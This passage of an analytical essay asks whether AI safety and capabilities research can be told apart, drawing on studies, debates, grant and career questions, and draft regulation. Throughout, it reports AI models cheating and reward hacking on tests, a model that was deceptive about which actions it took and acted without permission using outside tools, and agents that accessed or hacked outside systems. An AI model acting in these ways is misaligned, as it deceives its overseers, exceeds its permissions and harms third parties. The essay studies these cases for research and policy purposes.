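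GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is enormous, but it reflects differences in capability as well as conduct. Flash was 12 points behind Argon on the September version of the Intelligence Index, so it is a considerably weaker model than Astra. The differences are smaller between models of similar capability. Opus 5.5 cheated less than any Gemini 4 model, including Carbon, but its margin of error runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, and the top of that range is close to the lowest Gemini rate. Sol's rate of 1.1 per cent is just below the range. The cheating results therefore support the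 claim that equally capable models behave differently, though less firmly than the guessing results do. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

The models rank differently for safety in the two sets of results. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, yet it guessed on well over half of the questions it couldn't answer. Google's newest models cheated more but guessed far less, and Faisal reports that they were also among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. In the 2024 study, one number could summarise most differences in capability, but conduct seems harder to summarise that way. A project might therefore make a model safer in one respect and more dangerous in another, and anyone using measured effects to classify it would have to decide which respect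 matters more.

### Rates that depend on the setting

A cheating rate also depends heavily on the test conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, using more than 20,000 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 per cent of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The rate was 94 per cent among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat succeed. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70 per cent of agents who had previously seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who hadn't. A company might therefore find that an agent almost never cheats when tested alone, then put it in a team where it usually does.

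The prompt also affects how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. Models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs with the standard prompt, and in 8.5 per cent with a prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models, however, cheated more after a warning. A before-and-after test of a new training method has to use the same prompt both times, or researchers may credit the method with an improvement that the prompt caused.

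Testers also have to agree on what cheating is. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. AISI uses another AI model to detect this behaviour and treats its figures as minimums because that model may miss some cases. An agent that deletes another team's file might be cheating by Gray Swan's standard but not by AISI's, if nobody had told it to leave the file alone, so it would be a mistake to compare the two organisations' percentages. Comparisons using Artificial Analysis's results on harmful requests have a similar problem. It tests commercial models through their makers' own services but runs downloadable models on its own machines without the filters a company might add, because a determined criminal could do the same. This is a fair test of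 how useful each model would be to a criminal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on the models themselves.

Kouremetis's results show that cheating also distorts measures of capability. Under the standard prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. If a safety team stopped all of this cheating and left the models' honest abilities unchanged, the average pass rate would fall by about 15 percentage points, and the team might conclude that its method carries a heavy alignment tax. Counting only honest solutions would show no loss of capability.

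## The view that the two kinds of research cannot be separated

If stopping an agent from cheating can make it look less able, safety and capability may seem to be the same thing. One participant in a LessWrong debate wrote that "Alignment IS capabilities research". People who say this sort of thing may mean any of three claims:

- **Conceptual:** a system that does what its user wants is thereby more capable, so "aligned" and "capable" describe one property.
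- **Causal:** alignment work makes systems useful enough to sell, and the sales pay for more capable ones.
- **Dependency:** nobody can study alignment without capable models, so somebody has to build them.

The conceptual claim is about what words mean, and if it were true, the line between safety and capabilities research would be incoherent. The causal and dependency claims are about how research and business work, and both could be true even if the line is coherent.

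### Doing what the user wants

The usual example for the conceptual claim is a chess program, which suits the claim unusually well because its owner only wants it to win. But someone who uses an AI agent to run an office wants it to finish the work, report honestly on what it did and ask before doing anything risky. An agent can get better at one of these while getting worse at another.

That happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier OpenAI models at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed by being more deceptive about which actions it had and hadn't taken, and by pushing ahead without asking permission, sometimes using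 outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI decided not to release it.

If alignment and capability were one property, a model could not gain one while losing the other. A defender of the conceptual claim might reply that Astra was actually less capable, since customers want an honest assistant. But this reply uses "capable" to mean "useful, all things considered", and people who worry about AI becoming too capable mean something else. For example, an agent that hides its actions and never gives up is less useful to its owner but more worrying to everyone else.

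Even if "capabilities" is defined broadly, alignment research can be distinguished from other capabilities research, just as dentistry can be distinguished from other branches of medicine. A contributor to the EA Forum discussion of the chess example accepts that if the term covers anything that makes AI more useful or desirable to a person or company, alignment research is by definition a subset of capabilities research, but he adds that it is a very small one.

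The same contributor compares some possible AI systems to high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, invent and do science without compassion. He imagines that future systems will learn from rewards, somewhat as people learn from pain and pleasure. One research problem would be how to make a system learn faster from its rewards, and another would be which rewards would make it honest and kind. He thinks almost nobody works on the second problem, because companies could make a lot of money from AI without solving it. The person who started the discussion disagrees, pointing out that leading companies seem to be trying hard to make their models honest and cooperative. The two could hardly disagree about how much alignment research exists if neither could tell it from capabilities research.

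### Making systems good enough to sell

The causal claim is more plausible. Few customers will pay for an assistant that ignores instructions, so research that makes it follow them can increase a company's revenue, as happened with RLHF. The Astra decision also supports the claim, because poor alignment kept a more capable model off the market. If OpenAI had known how to remove the deception and the unauthorised actions, it would probably have released the model on schedule.

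The connection may also extend to training. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Under that policy, a researcher who invents a good safeguard also helps restart training.

This is one company's decision, so it shows that alignment can limit releases, but not that it usually does. Zeff describes it as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The decision also came at an unusual time. OpenAI had recently disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company under less scrutiny might have released the model anyway.

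The size of the effect is harder to establish. A participant in a LessWrong debate about whether to stop safety research estimated that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If all the safety researchers switched to capabilities and were equally good at it, they would increase that effort by less than 10 per cent. Their accidental contribution should presumably be smaller. This gives some reason to doubt that safety research drives AI progress, but it relies on researchers being interchangeable. RLHF, which began as alignment research, probably did more for the industry than the number of people working on it would suggest.

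Another participant argued that safety research makes models easier to use without making them larger, so it adds little to capabilities if progress comes mainly from scale. But easier-to-use models attract customers, and companies need the revenue to build larger models.

Safety research could greatly advance capabilities without making the line between the two incoherent. A brewery may sell much more beer by sponsoring a football club, but football and brewing remain different activities. The claim that safety research advances capabilities is a reason to doubt that a safety project will affect only safety.

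### Andrew Critch on safe systems and a safer world

The AI researcher Andrew Critch holds a strong version of the causal claim. He thinks that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies quickly use them to ship products and build better tools for their own developers. He bases this judgement on about 15 years of watching the field, not on measurements.

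His main argument does not depend on that judgement. He argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it and what they do with it. For example, an AI system that reliably obeys its user will obey a user who is building something dangerous, and a system that always tells the truth will answer that user's questions correctly.

A safer system can lead to more harm if people use it more. Suppose an agent causes an accident in one task out of 1,000, and a company gives it a million tasks a year, so it causes 1,000 accidents. If researchers halve the accident rate and the company responds by giving the agent three million tasks a year, it will cause 1,500 accidents. Whether this is worse overall also depends on how much good the extra tasks do and how dangerous the alternatives were.

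Critch thinks people confuse two contrasts. One is between technical work on safety and technical work on capabilities. The other is between making humanity safer and bringing AGI sooner. He also considers the second contrast a false choice, since an earlier AGI might be safer in some situations. For example, a long delay might let computing power build up, which a new AGI could then suddenly exploit. He was also happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public come to terms with AI.

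Critch wants researchers in every field to think about how other people will apply their work. This advice is compatible with the concept of technical safety research, which he needs in order to say that some advances in technical safety make humanity less safe. His argument is about whether the line matters, much like Resnik's point that some therapies are unacceptable and some enhancements are fine. Funders should not treat "safety research" as another name for "research that is good for humanity."

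### Needing capable models to study

The dependency claim appears in a LessWrong post from the time of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the title *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* isn't discussed more. Its author had given up research on AI strategy because too much depended on what AGI would turn out to be like. The argument is roughly:

1. To align AGI, researchers need to understand how it works.
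2. They don't yet understand this, and capabilities research will help them find out.
3. Capabilities research will probably go more slowly now than it would later, when computing power is cheaper.
4. Doing it now therefore leaves more time to turn what people learn into progress on alignment.

InstructGPT, for example, produced confident-sounding nonsense when it lacked information about a subject. This gave researchers a concrete case of something like deception to study, and gave people who only wanted accurate answers a reason to care about the problem.

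Critics replied that most capabilities research isn't aimed at understanding anything. One compared it to testing a new engine design and finding that it runs surprisingly well. The engineer learns a little, but would learn far more by filling the engine with sensors. The author answered that nobody can put sensors in an engine that doesn't exist. That is true, but it is a better reason to build one engine and study it than to build a faster one every year.

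The main disagreement is about step 4. One critic thought that more capabilities research now would bring AGI sooner without making its development more gradual. In that case, the effect would be like putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for some years.

Another commenter used invented numbers to ask whether total time matters more than time with the kind of system that will become AGI. People could have ten years to work on alignment, with that kind of system available only for the last two, or six years with it available throughout. If a year with the system is worth *k* years without it, the first schedule is worth 8 + 2*k* and the second is worth 6*k*. These are equal when *k* is 2, so the shorter schedule is better only if having the system makes researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation leaves out work that mainly needs time, such as training new researchers,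 which favors the longer schedule.

The dependency claim was probably more persuasive in 2022. Even then, one commenter said language models were powerful enough for researchers to do a lot without further advances, and today's models offer far more to study. But some problems may still appear only in more capable systems, particularly in agents that work alone for days.

Alignment research can depend on capabilities research and still be distinct from it. Scientists who develop a vaccine may have to grow the virus first, but growing a virus is not vaccination. The dependency matters to anyone who wants to restrict capabilities research, because a ban on building new models would also stop some alignment research. A regulator could allow for this by giving safety researchers access to existing models.

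### When AI systems do the alignment research

Building AI systems that can do alignment research is one of the hardest projects to classify as safety or capabilities research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well current agents can do alignment research. They chose ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

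The scoring program used three to five safety benchmarks for each problem. It rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's safety score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

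The agents did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while the researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their ideas and the researchers could not. Each winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score.

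The same skills would almost certainly serve capabilities research, because very little in the procedure is specific to safety apart from the benchmarks and the literature. Anthropic has published the code, and someone who replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics would have the beginnings of an automated capabilities researcher. Chen and colleagues ran 30 trials in which agents started from a safety researcher's idea, and these did no better than 30 trials in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the results came mostly from general skill at machine learning, although all the agents had read earlier research on the problems.

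These skills may even be more useful for capabilities. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. A serious alignment failure might appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would be slow. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that alignment research includes vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. Automated researchers could therefore produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leading developers to believe they had aligned a system when they hadn't.

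But two kinds of research can require the same skill and still be different. Cancer charities and casinos both employ statisticians, for example. In this study, the trained models became safer while their general performance held up fairly well, as one would hope from safety research. However, the researchers checked only for losses in capability, so they would have accepted a method that also made a model much better at mathematics. A funder should probably assess the automated researcher separately from the methods it finds, because the methods may be mostly about safety, while the automated researcher is a general-purpose tool.

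An earlier project comes closer to merging alignment with capability. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This matters for alignment because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents were scored on the share of lost performance that a method recovered, with 1 meaning that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic reports a final score of 0.97 on a chat dataset, at a cost of about $18,000. A higher score here means a more capable model. But training the model on correct answers would also score 1, by definition, without showing anyone how to supervise a model when correct answers are unavailable. The same performance can therefore come with or without progress on alignment.

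Chen and colleagues also asked the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 per cent in the released model. The test covered only the ten problems, so it doesn't show that Sonnet could replace the full training. But if poor alignment is what delays a release, faster alignment research could bring the next model to market sooner.

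### A definition that allows overlap

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety research by its aim of reducing harm from AI. They avoid much of this difficulty because they accept that one project can belong to several fields and don't define capabilities research. For them, a project that reduces harm by making a model more capable shows only that the two categories overlap.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, which means asking what concept it would be best to have, not only how people use a word now. They want a concept of AI safety that explains why the central examples of safety research belong together and that helps people reduce harm.

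They compare their definition with two narrower ones. The first limits AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems. They object that most technical safety research studies present systems, and that large and small harms often have the same cause. For example, a model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. The second definition treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power. They think either restriction would lead people to neglect useful projects for reasons unrelated to merit.

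They also argue that a broader definition would fail because it would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and it is hard to see what would then unite the field. Someone who thinks safety and capabilities are inseparable can reply that all the projects try to make AI systems do what people want, which seems enough to unite them. The case for keeping safety research separate therefore depends mainly on whether doing so helps to reduce harm.

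Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that ranks projects by how much they are expected to reduce harm. Such a community would be effective almost by definition, but its members would have to forecast what each project will do. Defining safety research by its aims doesn't help with this. A funder who accepted that definition would still have to work out which of the many projects that aim to reduce harm are likely to succeed.

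### Sorting research by its character

Ngo doubts that funders can make such forecasts and gives three reasons not to sort research by its impact. Great discoveries tend to have uses that nobody foresaw, alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good, and most machine learning research is too narrow to count as either alignment or capabilities.

He proposes sorting research by its character instead, along two axes. The first runs from average-case to worst-case behaviour. Most researchers want to improve how a model usually performs, while those at the worst-case end look for rare and serious misbehaviour, especially where the model predicts that nobody will notice. The second axis runs from engineering, or making things work, to science, or understanding how they work.

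Ngo cares most about the science of what happens inside a model. He compares today's machine learning researchers to the behaviourists, mid-twentieth-century psychologists who thought they could study only behaviour and not mental states. Behaviourism had trouble explaining how people understand sentences they have never heard before, and psychologists eventually studied thought as well. Ngo expects AI research to change in the same way. He would leave out some scientific work on neural networks, such as work on a better theory of training methods, because it would mainly help people design better training methods.

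He then defines capabilities research as work close to the corner for average-case engineering, and alignment research as work close to the opposite corner, where people study the worst case and the model's inner workings. Most projects fall somewhere in between. Ngo says he brings back the old terms because people won't stop using them, and he wants definitions that don't seem misguided.

A reader can often place a project in this scheme after reading the paper, which is an advantage over judging motives or distant effects. But the scheme would put Chen and colleagues' study well short of Ngo's alignment corner, although both its aim and its measured results make it look like safety research. The study's agents improved benchmark scores by repeatedly trying new training methods, which is engineering. Some of the tests were adversarial, but few looked for the very rare failures that interest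 Ngo most. Ngo could accept this placement, because he wants to move researchers towards work he considers more valuable, and he may not mind excluding some useful projects.

Research near the alignment corner can help capabilities too. One respondent to Ngo agrees but argues that average-case engineering, which is often enough to advance capabilities, is unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. If that is right, the axes are useful for identifying the work that people who care only about capabilities will neglect, even though they don't separate harmless research from dangerous research.

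### Judging each risk separately

A contributor to the EA Forum proposes dropping the distinction between safety and capabilities research and asking how each project affects each risk. Scalable oversight, for example, gives AI systems more accurate feedback, which makes them less likely to pursue goals that conflict with ours. But better feedback also makes the systems easier to sell, which may hasten misuse or an arms race.

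The same approach could apply to a method that would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra from acting without permission. A rough assessment might be:

| Risk | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent damages a customer's files or systems | Lower | It asks before taking a risky step. |
| People lose control of an AI system | Probably lower | They can refuse a dangerous step in advance, unless the system conceals it. |
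| A criminal uses an agent | Little change | It asks the criminal, who says yes. |
| Companies rush to build more powerful systems | Higher | They have one less reason to hold a model back. |

This is more informative than calling the method "safety research", and it would help a company decide what other precautions to take. But to approve or reject a project, a funder must still decide how much each risk matters, combine the effects and choose how good the total has to be. People who disagree about how AI might go wrong will weight the rows differently, so Ngo's second problem arises again.

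The proposal resembles the welfarist account of enhancement, which replaces a question about normal function with a question about what makes life better. Both focus on what people ultimately care about. But a doctor can usually ask a patient after a few months whether life has improved, and nobody can check in the same way whether a research project reduced the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Welfarism already faces the practical objection that an insurer can't easily measure how much a treatment will improve someone's life, and this objection is therefore even more serious for AI.

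Ngo's axes are more like Schwartz's test for disease than like welfarism. Schwartz's test combines how unusual a level of function is with how much harm it does. Both Schwartz and Ngo keep the old categories and look for better criteria for applying them.

The EA Forum contributor doesn't entirely give up the old label either, suggesting that research better for humanity than most other research might earn "the high-status title" of safety research. But this would change what the label means. A capabilities project could count as safety research if it reduced the most important risks, while an alignment project might not if it mainly helped a company release a dangerous model sooner. If people used the label in both senses, they would repeat the confusion that Critch describes.

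## The view that a rough line is good enough for some decisions

Judging every project against every risk takes more time and expertise than most people have. A funder with 300 applications may only want to know which to read first, and a rough line between safety and capabilities research may be good enough for that. People who defend the line this way can accept most of the objections to it, because they claim only that a vague line is useful when most cases are clear and some mistakes are tolerable.

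Health insurers have to work with a rough line between treatment and enhancement, because they must pay or refuse each bill and can't wait for philosophers to settle the exact boundary. Most bills are for things like broken legs, which are clearly treatment. An insurer that wrongly pays for an enhancement loses a known sum and spreads the loss over all its members. If it wrongly refuses a treatment, the patient can appeal, although the patient still suffers most from the mistake.

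Suppose 80 of a funder's 100 applications are clearly safety research or clearly not, and the funder does no better than chance on the other 20. It will misclassify about ten, wasting some grants and turning away some good projects. A large funder could tolerate that many errors, but even one might be too many for a regulator trying to prevent human extinction.

The share of clear cases can also shrink once money or permission depends on a label, because people then have a reason to redescribe their work. Cosmetic surgeons did this when they told insurers that they were relieving psychological suffering. Before relying on a rough line, it therefore helps to ask what harm a wrong classification would do and who would gain by causing one.

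Some evidence suggests that people can sort research consistently once they have a definition. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used a language model to label research papers and compared its labels with a second model's. Where the labels differed on whether a paper concerned ethics or safety at all, human reviewers agreed with the first model's label in 29 of 34 cases. The results also broadly matched a separate classification by Roytburg and Miller on ethics, but not on safety, because Roytburg and Miller counted work on robustness and on explaining models' outputs as safety. *Whose Safety?* treats the scope of safety as a choice. A funder can choose a definition and publish it, but anyone comparing safety budgets across companies needs them all to use the same one.

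### Grants

A funder that mistakes capabilities research for safety research usually loses the grant money and may cause some capability spillover. It can decline to renew the grant when it notices. Applicants gain from a wrong label, so the funder might pay in two instalments and hold back the second until it receives before-and-after tests of capability.

A funder who has decided which projects count as safety research must still decide which of them are good. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026) provides some evidence of how well experts agree on that second decision. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for safety experiments in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that score well on a benchmark fail in real use. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (comparable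 to a full-time safety researcher's work). Four of them scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues tested each preference by comparing it with the scores of the pair who had not taken part in that discussion. Chance would produce 50 per cent agreement.

| Preferences compared | Agreement (per cent) |
|---|---|
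| Same question, before discussion | 53 |
| Same question, after discussion | 49 |
| Same question, after discussion, strong confidence | 68 |
| Same question, after discussion, strong confidence, scores at least 2 points apart | 83 |
| Different questions, after discussion, strong confidence | 64 |
| Different questions, after discussion, strong confidence, scores at least 2 points apart | 79 |
| Final benchmark | 77 |

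The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. Each label records the preference of one researcher who felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. The 77 per cent figure therefore measures how often other experts agreed with a colleague who found the choice clear. It doesn't measure how often anyone was right, since nobody checked which experiments would have turned out better.

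It also doesn't measure how well experts can tell safety research from capabilities research, because all the proposals were for safety research and the researchers judged only their quality. Telling the two kinds of research apart is probably easier than ranking proposals by quality, just as a librarian can tell a cookbook from a novel without being able to say which of two novels is better.

Still, the results fit the limited defence quite well. A vague standard of quality worked for clear cases and failed for the rest, but clear cases were rare. Only about 5 per cent of preferences between proposals on the same question were both strongly confident and at least two points apart after discussion. A funder that finds clear cases equally rare when sorting safety from capabilities research shouldn't put much weight on the label.

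Discussion can correct some of the disagreements. In 17 per cent of all disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23 per cent came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise, and 21 per cent from different views on how much a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality matter. More careful reading won't settle those. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Grant reviewers with more time might agree more often.

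Having a model do the labelling wouldn't help yet. Claude Fable 5 matched the labels 60 per cent of the time, and none of the other models Baig and colleagues tested clearly beat chance.

### Careers

A rough line is usually good enough for someone choosing a job, too. Someone who chooses badly may lose a year or two, but they learn more about the work by doing it and can often change jobs. Employers have a reason to blur the line, because a job described as safety research may attract people who would turn down a capabilities job.

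Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped to create modern AI, recommends a different line in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter published in October. He urges people who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies, including those on safety teams. He argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because those efforts can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He also says that for years he played down colleagues' warnings so he could keep doing work he loved.

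Bengio has a non-commercial interest in the advice. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells readers that groups like his lack people like them. But LawZero also makes the advice more practical, because it gives people who leave somewhere to go. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

Bengio grants part of the case for staying. Employees have far more information and resources than the public, and they can speak out without leaving. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race between AI companies, key staff who remained publicly endorsed his warning, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Some jobs also offer influence that is hard to get elsewhere. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy,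 going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from a grantmaker to a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model.

Another argument for staying is that someone worse would take the job. Joe Benton, who worked on *TASTE*, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped because, if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

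The strength of this argument for staying depends on the person's job. If a company would replace a safety researcher with someone nearly as good, little is lost if the researcher leaves, and they could be more useful elsewhere. They have more reason to stay if the replacement would be much worse. The argument gives less support to someone building more powerful models, because it may show that the harm would happen without them, but not that they do any good by taking part.

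Company leaders use a similar argument when they say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether this justifies building superintelligence. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it. An employee could apply the same standard to their own reasons for staying.

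The line between safety and capabilities research can therefore help someone decide what to work on, but not where to work. For example, a researcher who studies deception at a frontier company is on the right side of Kokotajlo's line but not Bengio's.

### Publication

A team can't make its rivals forget a result once they have read it. When the capability spillover is uncertain, this is a reason to withhold the result, which the team can still release later. Until then, though, other safety researchers can't use or check it.

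One way to decide whether to publish a paper is to estimate how much it would help safety and capabilities, and how soon each effect would arrive without it. Suppose a team finds a training method that makes agents both more honest and faster. Large companies are already looking for ways to speed up their agents and would probably find the method within three months. University groups studying honesty would need two years. Withholding the paper would delay the capabilities gain by three months and much of the safety benefit by two years, so the team should probably publish. If no company were looking for such a method, it might be better to wait.

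The label "safety research" works well enough for deciding what to publish at the extremes, where a team might publish a warning that a popular agent deletes files but hold back a recipe for halving the cost of training. For work in between, the label doesn't settle the decision, and the team has to estimate how much publishing would also advance capabilities. This is especially true when the work's uses are hard to foresee, as with some interpretability findings.

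People may distort that estimate in either direction. Researchers build careers on their publications, which gives them a reason to underestimate spillover, while companies may exaggerate it to make a trade secret look like a safety precaution. A reviewer from outside the team with nothing to gain from either answer would help in the harder cases.

### A law against some research

A rough line is riskiest in a law. If work is misclassified, the law may punish a harmless researcher or allow the work it was meant to stop. Companies can also afford good lawyers to argue about the boundary.

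The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an example. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI). They define ASI as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article VIII of the draft restricts "research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". This includes:

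- training methods for general-purpose AI "that would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", or would greatly reduce the computing power needed to build such systems
- training methods that would let people develop ASI outside monitored sites or get around the agreement's limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

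Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. An international body would divide restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish.

Article VIII contains no exemption for safety research, even though it comes from an organisation with a long history in alignment. A method that makes models much more capable is dangerous whatever its inventor intended. An exemption would also reward companies for relabelling capabilities research as safety research. They already present capability gains as safety gains when only their reputations are at stake, and they would try much harder if the label let them continue research that was illegal for everyone else.

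The article on training is more flexible, as it lets the international body authorise training runs above the usual limits for activities such as "safety evaluations" and medical technology. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these exceptions as covering "narrow safety or medical purposes", which sounds broader. Many safety projects aren't evaluations, so the wording could affect whether a team's training run is authorised.

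### One project under the draft

Recall the invented university project that trains a software agent to check its plans before acting, which makes unauthorised deletions much rarer and raises the share of completed tasks by ten percentage points. Under MIRI's draft, officials would have to settle several questions:

1. **Is the method limited to one application?** Probably not. An agent that checks its plans may do many other jobs better, so the team can't rely on the permission for applied research.
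2. **How much computing does the training need?** Below 10²² operations, the training itself needs no approval. Above that, the team has to report it, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors and use only techniques on an approved list, where a new method is unlikely to appear. Further training of a model that predates the agreement is illegal above 10²³ operations unless the international body makes an exception.
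3. **Does the method "significantly" increase capabilities?** The draft gives no figure, so officials must decide whether ten percentage points is enough.

A cautious official might classify the project as controlled research and monitor the results, while a stricter one could prohibit it. Both readings of the text would be reasonable.

The agreement would also change the baseline, which is what would have happened without the project. Before the agreement, the project counted as pure safety research because the company's own update would have brought the same gain in completed tasks. Under the agreement, that update might be illegal. The whole gain would then be due to the project, which would count as partly capabilities research even though its method hadn't changed.

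If the team got the same results by adding instructions to the prompt, it would avoid the limits on training, because prompting doesn't change the model's parameters. The work might still fall under Article VIII, since the commentary on that article also counts better methods of running a finished model as algorithmic progress.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and expect their restrictions to be fairly broad within AI. If a single missed project could lead to extinction, it makes sense to accept many unnecessary refusals. But one condition the draft suggests for lifting the restrictions is an alignment field with years of success behind it, and officials who blocked too much alignment research would delay that.

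The draft has ways to reduce such mistakes. The international body would answer researchers' questions about the boundary, much as insurers tell patients before an operation whether they will pay. It would also revise the definitions. The list of approved techniques would help too, because a list is easier to follow than a definition. Scher and colleagues mention the guidelines from the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, which prohibited particular experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. A list of AI techniques would need revising much more often.

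If companies couldn't exploit a safety exemption, they would have more reason to call their work an application. The draft lists scientific discovery as a permitted application, but a system that could make discoveries in every science would be about as general as AI can get. To catch such cases, the draft suggests interviewing researchers and placing American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. It estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, so governments could probably keep track of many of them. These measures would help make up for a vague definition, but they would be very intrusive.

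### Why not just limit computing power?

A government could avoid most of these problems by limiting only the computing power used to train a model, which inspectors can measure. MIRI's draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but Scher and colleagues don't think a compute limit alone is enough. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the requirement for a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fall a hundredfold, to 10²⁴, in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the Transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

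MIRI's limit was already low when the draft came out in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a model near the frontier that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set it this low partly to allow for better algorithms, but regulators would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and the draft's commentary expresses doubt that anyone could monitor those.

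If algorithms keep improving this quickly, limiting only computing power will leave much of AI progress unaffected, and the definition of restricted research will matter more. This would make regulation harder, because regulators can count chips much more easily than they can classify research. But researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms, so limiting it would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

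### The European exemption for research

The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The exemption depends on when and where the work takes place, so officials don't have to decide whether it is safety or capabilities research.

Even this line leaves room for dispute over companies' internal tests. Suppose a company is testing an agent on its own machines when the agent escapes and hacks someone else's. The company could say it intended to run an internal test, and regulators could answer that the agent attacked real computers. Benton mentions a recent attack on an outside system, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

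The exemption also gives companies a reason to call their work testing. A company could keep a powerful model in-house for months, use it for much of its own work and still describe it as under development. To apply the exemption sensibly, regulators would need to know how the company was using the model.

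## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a test case

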